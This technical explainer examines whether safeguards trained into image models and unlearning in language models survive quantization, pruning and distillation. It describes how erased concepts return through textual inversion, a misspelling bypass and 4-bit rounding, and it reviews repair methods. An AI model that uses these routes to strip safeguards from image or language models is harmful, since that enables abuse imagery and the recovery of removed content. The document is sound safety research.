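# Do Safeguards Trained into Image Models Survive Quantization, Pruning and Distillation?

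## How image models are protected and how they are compressed

An image model is a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. Most current ones are diffusion or flow-matching models, in which a neural network turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Two widely used families are Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs. Their developers publish the weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine what the network does) of many versions, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run them.

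Without protection, image models can produce sexual images of real people, child abuse imagery and imitations of living artists. Developers therefore train safeguards into the weights to limit what a model draws or to mark its output as machine-made. Other people then compress those weights because the original models are too large or too slow for ordinary hardware. Compression can weaken a safeguard while the model still produces attractive pictures, because picture quality and the safeguard may depend on different weights. How likely this is depends on which part of the model holds the safeguard and how compression changes that part.

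### From prompt to picture

A typical image model has three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A denoiser, guided by those embeddings, turns noise into a compressed image. An image decoder expands the compressed image into pixels.

The design goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which moved the denoising from pixels to a smaller representation called a latent. The latents come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress and restore images. Generating an image from text uses only the restoring half, the decoder, because the compressing half is needed only in training, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a network that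 matches images with captions. Newer models use much larger text encoders, such as the complete multimodal language model in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025).

The three parts are separate networks, often stored in separate files, so someone can compress one and leave the others alone. In *FLUX.2-dev-gguf*, for example, the volunteer city96 tells users to download the denoiser, the text encoder (a 24-billion-parameter language model from Mistral) and the VAE separately.

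Generation starts with a latent filled with random noise. The denoiser takes in this latent, the text embeddings and the current noise level, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler, a short piece of ordinary code, removes part of the predicted noise, and the slightly cleaner latent returns to the denoiser. This loop repeats with the same weights, for 50 steps by default in FLUX.1 [dev], and the decoder then turns the final latent into the picture.

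Flow-matching models such as FLUX run the same loop with a different prediction. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, write the noisy latent as a point on a straight line between a clean latent $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$:

$$z_t = (1-\sigma_t)\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,x_1$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, near 1 at the start of generation and near 0 at the end. The denoiser learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which is the direction of the line, and the sampler moves along the line from the noisy end to the clean one.

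In early Stable Diffusion models, the prompt reaches the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a word's embedding $c$ by two weight matrices to give a key, $W_k c$, and a value, $W_v c$. The key determines which regions of the picture the word affects, and the value determines what it contributes there. FLUX passes text and image through the same attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention layers. Several erasure methods depend on how the prompt reaches the denoiser.

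### Guidance

A denoiser that simply follows its training tends to follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developer blanks out the prompt at random in some of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. During generation, the software runs the denoiser twice at each step and combines the two predictions:

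$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that a denoiser with weights $\theta$ predicts, $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$, with $\alpha = 1 + w$.) A scale of 0 ignores the prompt, and a scale of 1 gives the plain prompted prediction. Above 1, guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) notes that this can improve adherence to the prompt but reduce variety. Suppose that for one number in the latent the denoiser predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a scale of 3.5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 3.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.25.

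FLUX.1 [dev] reaches a similar result with a single pass per step. Its developer trained it to take the guidance scale as an extra input and output the guided prediction directly. Ziv and Sharif call this guidance distillation and distinguish it from distillation to fewer steps, since FLUX.1 [dev] still needs 50 steps.

### Where each safeguard sits

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the training data. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from the older model and 417 from the filtered one. Filtering thus cut the number of flagged images by only about half, and a developer who later finds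 a gap has to retrain the model. However, the content that was filtered out was never in the weights, so there is no edit for compression to undo.

Concept erasure comes later and takes far fewer resources. The developer edits a finished model, nearly always in the denoiser, to stop it generating a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. Black Forest Labs combines erasure with filtering. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company filters pornographic material out of the training data and then suppresses certain concepts in several rounds of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow goal). It reports that the fine-tuning cut the model's vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints.

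Refusal, in which the model itself declines a request, requires a model that can write text as well as generate images. An ordinary diffusion model cannot decline, so it returns a picture for every prompt. When outside testers rated the FLUX.2 models, the defensive responses they recorded were images that ignored the prompt, were cropped or were partly obscured. Using a language model as the text encoder does not change this by itself. Qwen-Image uses its language model to extract features from the prompt, so a refusal that the language model would write as a chatbot never reaches the user as text. Refusal in this sense occurs in systems where one model both converses and produces images, or where a language model handles the request before the image model receives it.

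An output watermark is a hidden signal that a detector can read, and it can be added in three places. A developer can fine-tune the decoder to add the signal as it produces pixels, or fine-tune the denoiser to put the signal in the latent. The software can also arrange the starting noise in a secret pattern, which the detector recovers by running the denoising backwards from the finished picture. This last method changes no weights, but compressing the model can still affect it because recovery depends on the path the denoiser takes from noise to picture.

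An external filter is a separate program that checks the prompt or the finished image, so compressing the denoiser does not change it. However, users can remove it. The first release of Stable Diffusion included such a filter, but users could easily switch it off because the code was public. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open models and requires their use in the licence, but this works only if users comply. Researchers turned to safeguards inside the weights mainly because filters are easy to remove.

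### Three families of concept erasure

**Fine-tuning.** Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, uses the model's own knowledge of a concept to train the concept away. It aims for a model in which an image $x$ becomes less probable the more strongly the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, connects it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

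The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. A diffusion model's noise predictions correspond to gradients of log-probabilities, so Bayes' rule turns this aim into a target for the denoiser:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

This is the guidance formula with a negative scale. During training, the copy being edited generates a partly denoised image for the concept. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with no prompt. Training then reduces the squared difference between the edited copy's prompted prediction and the target. Training requires the concept's name but no pictures.

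With the numbers used above and $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, where the original predicted 0.5. Guidance then amplifies the edit, as it does everything else that depends on the prompt. If the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, a scale of 3.5 gives 0.2 + 3.5 × (−0.3) = −0.85 instead of 1.25. A small change in the weights can therefore have a large effect on the picture. ESD changes the weights only slightly because it trains for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so few weights can move more than about 0.01 in total.

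The effect of erasure also depends on which weights are changed. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which suits concepts that users request by name. When used on Van Gogh's style, it removed the style for prompts that named him and left other painters' styles largely intact. ESD-u changes the denoiser's other layers and suppresses the concept regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

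**Closed-form editing.** Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did away with training and computed the new weights directly. Their method, UCE, replaces the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers. Each new matrix $W$ is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

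The set $E$ holds the concepts to erase and $P$ those to preserve. The first sum pulls the output for each erased concept towards a substitute $v_i^*$: an artist's name receives the output that the old matrix gave for "art", and "nudity" receives the output for an empty prompt. The second sum holds the preserved concepts in place. The problem has an exact solution. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the embeddings of the erased concepts, the columns of $V$ their substitutes, and the columns of $Y$ the embeddings of the preserved concepts. Then

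$$W = \big(V X^\top + W^{\text{old}}\, Y Y^\top\big)\big(X X^\top + Y Y^\top\big)^{-1}$$

and the whole edit takes less than a minute. UCE could erase 100 artists with little loss of general quality. At 500 the model broke down: its FID, a measure of distance from real images on which lower is better, rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

**Adapters.** An adapter, or LoRA, freezes a layer's weights and adds to them the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta\theta = BA$. Training changes only these two matrices. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used adapters to erase concepts from flow-matching models such as FLUX, on which older methods work poorly. The follow-up, *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), explains why. Methods such as ESD-x and UCE edit cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. Some older methods also choose which concepts to preserve by word similarity in the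 text encoder, and in T5, FLUX's encoder, the nearest neighbours of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl".

EraseAnything keeps the ESD target, with velocity in place of noise, and adds a penalty on the image's attention to the unwanted word. Other terms in its loss preserve unrelated concepts. Fan and colleagues also tried setting that attention to zero at generation time, without any training, but a misspelling such as "Nikke" for "Nike" bypassed this.

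The families overlap. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as training one adapter per concept, then fusing up to 100 of them into the model with a closed-form step. UCE also has a version for newer models, which Ziv and Sharif applied to the layers where the text first enters the denoiser. If the developer merges an adapter into the weights, quantization rounds it along with everything else. An adapter shipped separately can stay at full precision, but a user can also delete it.

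Erasure often leaves the concept in the weights and only stops ordinary prompts from producing it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back. One method was textual inversion, which searches for an artificial embedding that makes the edited model draw the concept again. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognized the concept.

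| Erasure method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept improbable, withstood the textual inversion search but did much more damage to unrelated concepts. Developers would rather use the gentler methods, but these leave traces of the concept that a later change to the weights could in principle expose. Textual inversion is a deliberate attack, whereas compression has no target, so these figures show that recovery is possible but not that compression causes it.

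### Three kinds of compression

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. In its uniform form, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Q-Diffusion*, give as

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(w/s),\; c_{\min},\; c_{\max}\big)$$

the procedure divides a weight $w$ by the step size $s$, rounds to the nearest whole number, cuts off anything beyond the limits $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, and multiplies by $s$ again. The file stores the whole number, along with one step size for a whole group of weights.

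The number of bits determines how many values are available. Developers usually publish image models in 16-bit floating-point formats such as BF16, whose values lie closer together near zero. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16. If a group of weights lies between −0.7 and 0.7, a suitable step size for 4-bit integers from −8 to 7 is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8-bit integers, the step size shrinks to about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.2315. An edit that moved this weight from 0.234 to 0.244 would be lost at 4 bits, since both values round to 0.2. In some low-bit formats, the step size varies with the size of the weight. FP8 and NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, are small floating-point formats, and NF4 spaces its 16 values to suit weights that follow a bell curve.

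Image models are harder to quantize than networks that run once per input, because each denoising step starts from the slightly wrong result of the previous step. Li and colleagues measured the error across steps and found that it built up quickly at 4 bits. To reduce it, they tuned the rounding on latents from all stages of generation, so that the quantized denoiser's outputs stayed close to the original's on average. With 4-bit weights, the FID then rose by at most 2.34, compared with more than 100 for conventional methods. However, an average over ordinary images gives little weight to an erased concept, so a quantizer can do well on this measure whether or not the erasure survives.

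**Pruning** removes weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, often those with the smallest magnitude. The network keeps its shape, so this saves memory or time only if the file format or the hardware can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters, attention heads or layers, which makes the network smaller on any hardware but removes useful weights along with useless ones. *Diffusion Models on the Edge* (Zheng, 2025), a survey of image generation on phones and other small devices, treats pruning as a complement to quantization, and one model can undergo both.

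**Distillation** trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Distillation to a smaller network gives the student fewer weights, which reduces the computation at each step. Distillation to fewer steps trains the student to generate an image in one to four steps instead of the dozens the teacher needs. This kind of student often keeps the teacher's architecture and starts from its weights. Many few-step models also learn to imitate the teacher's guided output, so they run without the guidance formula and its second pass. Some models combine both kinds of distillation, such as the FLUX.2 [klein] series, which Black Forest Labs describes as distilled in size and in steps.

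Quantization and pruning alter the protected model's weights. Distillation trains new weights for a student model, so the student keeps a safeguard only to the extent that training teaches it to reproduce that safeguard.

### Who compresses the models, and what gets tested

Developers do some of the compression themselves. FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion parameters and, according to the instructions in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* code repository, needs a data-centre graphics processor of the H100 class. The company therefore worked with Hugging Face, the largest public hub for model files, on quantized versions for home computers. Hugging Face's *FLUX.2-dev-bnb-4bit* stores the denoiser and the text encoder in NF4 but leaves the VAE unquantized, so the conversion would alter the weights behind an erasure in the denoiser but not those behind a watermark in the decoder. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2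 dev NVFP4* provides the model in Nvidia's format, along with a mixed version that keeps a small set of weights at 16 bits.

Hardware makers have their own reasons to support compression, since low-bit formats show off new chips. In 2025, NVIDIA worked with Black Forest Labs to run FLUX.1 at 4 bits on NVIDIA's consumer graphics cards. The two companies did the same for FLUX.2 [klein]. The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* reports the developer's claim that NVFP4 makes the model up to 2.7 times as fast and cuts memory use by up to 55 percent.

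Volunteers produce most of the variety by converting published weights to GGUF, a file format for quantized models, and uploading them in a range of sizes. In city96's *FLUX.1-dev-gguf*, the 16-bit file is 23.8 gigabytes and the smallest is 4.03, or about 2.7 bits per weight. In the spring of 2025, city96's *FLUX.1 dev gguf* page showed 141,118 downloads in a month, and Hugging Face listed 31 quantized versions of the model. By July 2026, the page for labuji's *FLUX.1-dev-gguf* listed 72 quantized versions. Users can also get such files through other software. The *FLUX.2-dev* documentation for Xinference, a program for running models on one's own machines, offers city96's conversions in 13 quantized formats.

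Safety testing has not kept up with compression. Before releasing FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs had the testing firm Cinder try nearly 4,000 prompts designed to elicit abuse imagery and non-consensual sexual images. The tests covered five named models, FLUX.2 [dev] and the four distilled [klein] models, none of which is quantized. Volunteers who compress models tend to judge the results by eye. In *Krea 2 GGUF*, a conversion of another company's model, molbal says the 5-bit files look very close to the original and the 4-bit files look slightly soft in fine detail. These comparisons cover image quality, which is what most users want to know about, but not safeguards.

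One file can also combine several changes. To make *FLUX.2 dev Turbo*, ChrisColeTech merged another company's speed-up adapter into FLUX.2 [dev], which cut generation to 12 steps, and then quantized the merged model at several levels. Cinder's results for FLUX.2 [dev] apply to the weights before either change.

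## Why rounding weights can undo unlearning in language models

Most of what researchers know about quantization and removed content comes from language models, where removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. For example, a developer takes a model that can recite a set of news articles and trains it further until it no longer can. The removal may look complete at full precision, but after the weights are converted to 4 bits, the model can sometimes recite some of the articles again, even though the conversion involves no training and no access to the articles. The usual explanation is that unlearning changes each weight so little that most weights round to the same values they would have without unlearning. This explanation fits some measurements well and others badly, and fixes based on it have had mixed results.

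### Why unlearning moves weights so little

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, unlike refusal training, whose response to compression is a separate matter. The developer splits the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Most methods then minimize a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

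The forgetting term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain term falls as it gets better on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight.

The simplest forgetting term is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, and on its own it usually ruins the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, and its effect weakens once the model finds the forget-set text much less probable than the original did. For the retain term, the developer either continues ordinary training on the retain set or penalizes drift from the original model's predictions on that set.

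This recipe tends to change weights only slightly. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that three standard benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B at 0.0003. The retain term also limits changes to the weights that other abilities depend on. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the changes in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, after gradient ascent on BBC news articles combined with training on a retain set. The average weight had changed by about 0.00003, and 83 percent of the weights had not changed at all.

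### What rounding does to a small edit

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) uses a common rule that sets the step size by dividing the largest weight in a group by 7 at 4 bits and by 127 at 8 bits. If the largest weight is 0.07, the step size is 0.01 at 4 bits and about 0.00055 at 8 bits.

If unlearning moves one weight in the group from 0.0312 to 0.0320, both values round to 0.03 at 4 bits, and the edit vanishes. At 8 bits, the old value rounds to 57 steps, or 0.0314, and the new one to 58 steps, or 0.0320. The edit survives but shrinks from 0.0008 to 0.00055.

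If 4-bit rounding gave nearly every weight the same value before and after unlearning, the quantized unlearned model would be almost the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge. This is how Zhang and colleagues explain why the knowledge returns. A weight close to the boundary between two rounded values needs only a tiny change to cross it, so their further claim that a change must exceed the step size to show up after rounding is too strict.

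The following derivation, which does not come from the literature, tests how far the explanation goes. Call the range of values that round to the same number a bin, and suppose that the weights lie evenly within their bins. An edit of size $d$, smaller than the step size $s$, then carries a weight across a boundary with probability $p = d/s$. In the example this is 0.0008/0.01, or 8 percent. A weight that crosses moves by a full step, 12.5 times the intended edit. The average change over many weights is therefore

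$$p \cdot s + (1-p)\cdot 0 = d$$

which is exactly the intended edit. Rounding preserves the edit on average but replaces many small changes with a few large ones. This adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d(s-d)}$, here 0.0027, more than three times the edit itself.

Whether the edit still works depends on how many weights act together. Each output of a layer is a sum over $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. In the most favourable case, all inputs have the same magnitude and every edit pushes the sum in the same direction. The intended shift in the sum is then larger than the rounding noise by a factor of

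$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,p}{1-p}}$$

For 4,096 inputs, the width of Llama 2 7B, and $p$ = 8 percent, the factor is about 19. The edit's effect would still be clear even though 92 percent of the weights round to the same value as before. Real edits align less closely, so their factors are lower. Even so, we cannot conclude that a model has reverted from the count of unchanged weights alone.

This matters for the most direct measurement of the mechanism, the bin-change fraction: the share of weights that round to a different value because of unlearning. Mishra and Mehreen report its complement, the share that stay in the same bin, for their Llama 2 model. Converted to bin changes, their figures are:

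| Precision | Step size for the whole model | Bin changes, one step size for the whole model | Bin changes, one step size per weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 0.00% | 0.06% |

They conclude that at 4 bits the quantized unlearned model is practically the same as the quantized original. But about 99 percent of the weights also stay in their bins at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning survives. The noise calculation can reconcile the two results. With 4,096 inputs, the effect of an edit can at best be about 6 times the noise at 8 bits, where 1.0 percent of weights change bins, but only about 1.6 times the noise at 4 bits, where 0.06 percent do.

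The 4-bit fractions probably exaggerate the problem for real files. A step size of 0.268 implies a range of about 4.3 between the smallest and largest weights, so a few extreme weights determine the step for all the others. Practical 4-bit formats give each small group of weights its own step size, which is usually much smaller, so more edits should cross a rounding boundary. The same arithmetic applies to image models, but whether it determines the outcome there needs to be tested.

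### The first evidence of recovery

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with MUSE, an unlearning benchmark with two collections of text. One is made up of BBC news articles. The other uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either form of the retain term, then rounded the weights of the six resulting models to 8 and 4 bits.

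To measure verbatim recall, they gave each model the opening of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the real text. They also scored the models' answers to questions about the forget set and the retain set. The table shows the results on the novels for the methods with a retain term, along with the original model and a model trained without the novels for comparison.

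| Model | Verbatim recall, full precision | Verbatim recall, 8 bits | Verbatim recall, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
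| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

At 8 bits, almost none of the unlearned knowledge came back. At 4 bits, three of the four methods lost most of their effect. For gradient ascent with the drift penalty, Zhang and colleagues report that retained knowledge rose from 13 percent (a score of 13.0) to about 89 percent (75.6). The first percentage appears to be relative to the original model's full-precision score, and the second to its 4-bit score. Measured against the full-precision original throughout, the rise is from 13 to 76 percent. The starting point is also uncertain, because another table in the paper pairs the same 4-bit result with a full-precision score of 23.8. The rise is large on any of these figures. Across all methods with a retain term, average retained knowledge rose from 21 to 83 percent.

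The scores for retained knowledge are the best evidence that these models reverted. At full precision, the scores ranged from 34 to 59 because the unlearning methods had damaged other knowledge by different amounts. At 4 bits, they all fell between 50 and 54, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Rounding had undone the side effects of unlearning as well as the unlearning, which random noise would be unlikely to do. The recitation score of the model trained without the novels also stayed at 13.6, so rounding does not make a model better at reciting text it never learned.

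After gradient ascent with retain training, quantization brought back facts about the novels but not their exact wording. The model's score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the quantized original's 36.8, while its verbatim recall reached only 17.9.

More sophisticated quantization methods did not help more than plain rounding. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, use sample text to keep the quantized model's behaviour close to that of the full-precision model. On the news articles, gradient ascent with the drift penalty scored 33.2 with GPTQ and 33.7 with AWQ, compared with 33.8 with plain rounding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sample text is too general to preserve the removal of particular content.

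Mishra and Mehreen later obtained nearly the same result on the news articles. For gradient ascent with retain training, they measured a rise in verbatim recall from 0.0 at full precision to 24.4 at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues had measured a rise from 0.0 to 25.0.

### Later results that fit less well

Khan and Sohel used a different setup to test seven unlearning methods. They loaded Llama 3 8B in the 4-bit format NF4, trained 16-bit adapters to do the unlearning, and then simulated quantization by rounding the numbers in the adapters. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, with 400 questions to forget.

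Rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back some of the answers for all four methods that had unlearned them. With gradient ascent, accuracy on the questions meant to be forgotten rose from 2.8 to 26.2 percent. With GradDiff, which adds training on a retain set, it rose from 0.8 percent, the lowest at full precision, to 15.1 percent. Accuracy on the retained questions hardly changed, so this was not a general shift in ability. The other three methods had never unlearned the material, and at full precision their models still correctly answered 58 to 64 percent of the questions meant to be forgotten.

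Khan and Sohel's results do not support their conclusion that 8-bit quantization is harmless. At 8 bits, accuracy on the forgotten questions was zero for all seven methods, but a harmless conversion would have left the three failed methods at around 60 percent. Their scores of zero suggest a fault or damage from the simulation, which used one step size for all the adapter weights at 8 bits but a separate one for each row at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues still provide better evidence that 8-bit quantization is safe.

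The pattern also reversed when Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the model and quantized the result with bitsandbytes, a standard software library. This procedure is closer to how people prepare a model for release. Accuracy on the forgotten questions did not recover at 4 bits and recovered modestly at 8. With gradient ascent, it was 7.0 percent before quantization, 1.4 percent at 4 bits and 11.0 percent at 8 bits. With GradDiff, it was 4.3 percent before quantization, 0.3 percent at 4 bits and 7.1 percent at 8 bits. Khan and Sohel do not report accuracy on retained questions for these merged models, so the low 4-bit scores might partly reflect general damage.

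They explain the adapter results by the steepness of the loss, not by weights returning to their old values. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on the forget set by $M$ while moving the weights a distance of at most $\rho$. The slope must then be at least $M/\rho$ somewhere along that path. A method that forgets a lot while moving the weights little therefore ends up where the loss is steep, and a small disturbance there can undo much of the forgetting. This is a good reason to expect fragility, but it gives only an upper limit on how much rounding could restore. Rounding errors point in no particular direction, so they may just as well push the model further from the forgotten answers.

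The largest set of models comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They produced 150 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using eight methods with many settings, and compared the models before and after conversion to NF4. For each measure of remaining knowledge, they scored stability as

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the values before and after quantization. A value of 1 means no change. An earlier formula penalized only rises, so a model that quantization had damaged counted as perfectly stable. Lee and colleagues' version counts changes in both directions, and they sort models into those that recovered knowledge and those whose scores fell. Falls were common: measures of verbatim extraction and of word overlap with the correct answer dropped in many models after quantization, which they attribute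 to impaired text generation.

The average stability for word overlap was 0.934 among models that had forgotten the material and kept at least 80 percent of their general ability. The NPO model that went from 0.4 to 66.0 in the table above would score about 0.01 by the same formula, so at most about one in fifteen of these models can have recovered that much of the material.

Lee and colleagues also used activation patching to examine the models' internal states. They ran the original model on a question from the forget set, replaced its internal state at one layer with the unlearned model's state, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. If the unlearned model's state still contains the fact, the probability hardly changes. Repeating this for each layer gives a score from 0, if the knowledge is intact, to 1, if it is as absent as in a model that never had it.

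One model trained to prefer "I don't know" as an answer had an internal score of 0.21 for the fact that an invented author wrote historical fiction. Most of that knowledge remained in the model, even though the training had suppressed the answer. Across the models, these internal scores were stable under quantization, at 0.968. Hidden knowledge is evidently common, but rounding the weights does not always expose it.

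The size of the edits may explain part of the disagreement. For most methods, Lee and colleagues used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, up to five times the rate used in MUSE, and larger edits are more likely to survive rounding. But the studies also differ in model size, training data and quantizer, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

### Repairs that make the edits larger

If small edits are the problem, a developer can train at a higher learning rate, but doing this throughout the model harms its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed SURE, which raises the rate in only part of the model. It measures how strongly the forgetting loss depends on each module, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block. SURE updates only the top 1 to 10 percent of modules, at learning rates of 0.00005 to 0.0002.

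On the novels, SURE largely stopped verbatim text from returning. Gradient ascent with the drift penalty and SURE scored 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits, compared with 75.6 at 4 bits without SURE. NPO with retain training stayed at zero. Facts about the novels were harder to remove. NPO with the drift penalty and SURE scored 36.9 on questions about them at 4 bits, no better than the quantized original model. SURE also risked seriously damaging the model. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with gradient ascent and retain training, the model's score on a trivia test fell from 6.7 to zero at full precision and its score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

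In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used adapters for the same purpose, training them for Llama 2 7B at learning rates of 0.0001 or more and merging them into the weights before rounding. An adapter concentrates the change in a few directions, although the merged update still changes nearly every weight in the matrix. The edits are larger mostly because of the higher learning rate, which the adapter's restricted form makes tolerable.

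The best result came from gradient ascent with the drift penalty on the novels. The adapter version scored 0.0 on questions about the novels at both precisions, and its verbatim recall at 4 bits was only 0.14. It scored 50.3 on retained knowledge at 4 bits, compared with 44.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

However, this experiment cannot show that adapters prevent recovery, because ordinary fine-tuning produced no clear recovery either. With the same objective, verbatim recall was 0.0 at full precision and at 4 bits, and the score on questions about the novels fell from 34.6 to 23.6. Zhang and colleagues got sharply different results on the same benchmark. Abitante and colleagues do show that adapters can preserve more of the model's other knowledge at 4 bits. On the news articles, even the unlearning was weak. NPO with retain training and an adapter scored 37.8 for verbatim recall at 4 bits,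 which is worse than the 23.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and not far below the original model's 46.4.

Another option is to choose whole layers. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, give each layer $\ell$ a score:

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

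The gradients measure how strongly each loss responds to a change in the layer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A layer scores high when editing it causes much forgetting and little harm. The method starts with the highest-scoring layers and adds another only if the model has not yet forgotten enough.

Ranjan and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 1B with TOFU and reported residual memorization on a scale from 0 to 10. The original model scored 5.80.

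| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain training | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Layer selection | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

At 4 bits, the two selective methods had equal memorization, well below that of ordinary NPO, but both had lost some of their effect. With layer selection, memorization nearly doubled between full precision and 4 bits, and the utility score fell from 2.90 to 2.04. About two thirds of the rise in memorization had already occurred at 8 bits, so these results are also evidence against assuming that 8-bit conversion is generally safe.

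*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal test to find the feed-forward blocks that store the knowledge. The test adds noise to a question until the model can no longer answer it, then restores one component at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Training then changes only those blocks, pushing the internal states for the unwanted material away from their original positions.

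Fang and colleagues protect other abilities by restricting the updates to directions that have little effect on retained material. In the strict form, an update $\Delta w$ satisfies $x \cdot \Delta w = 0$ for every retained input $x$, so the layer's output for that input stays the same. They report near-complete removal, with general ability falling by 3.1 percent on MUSE and 1.7 percent on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

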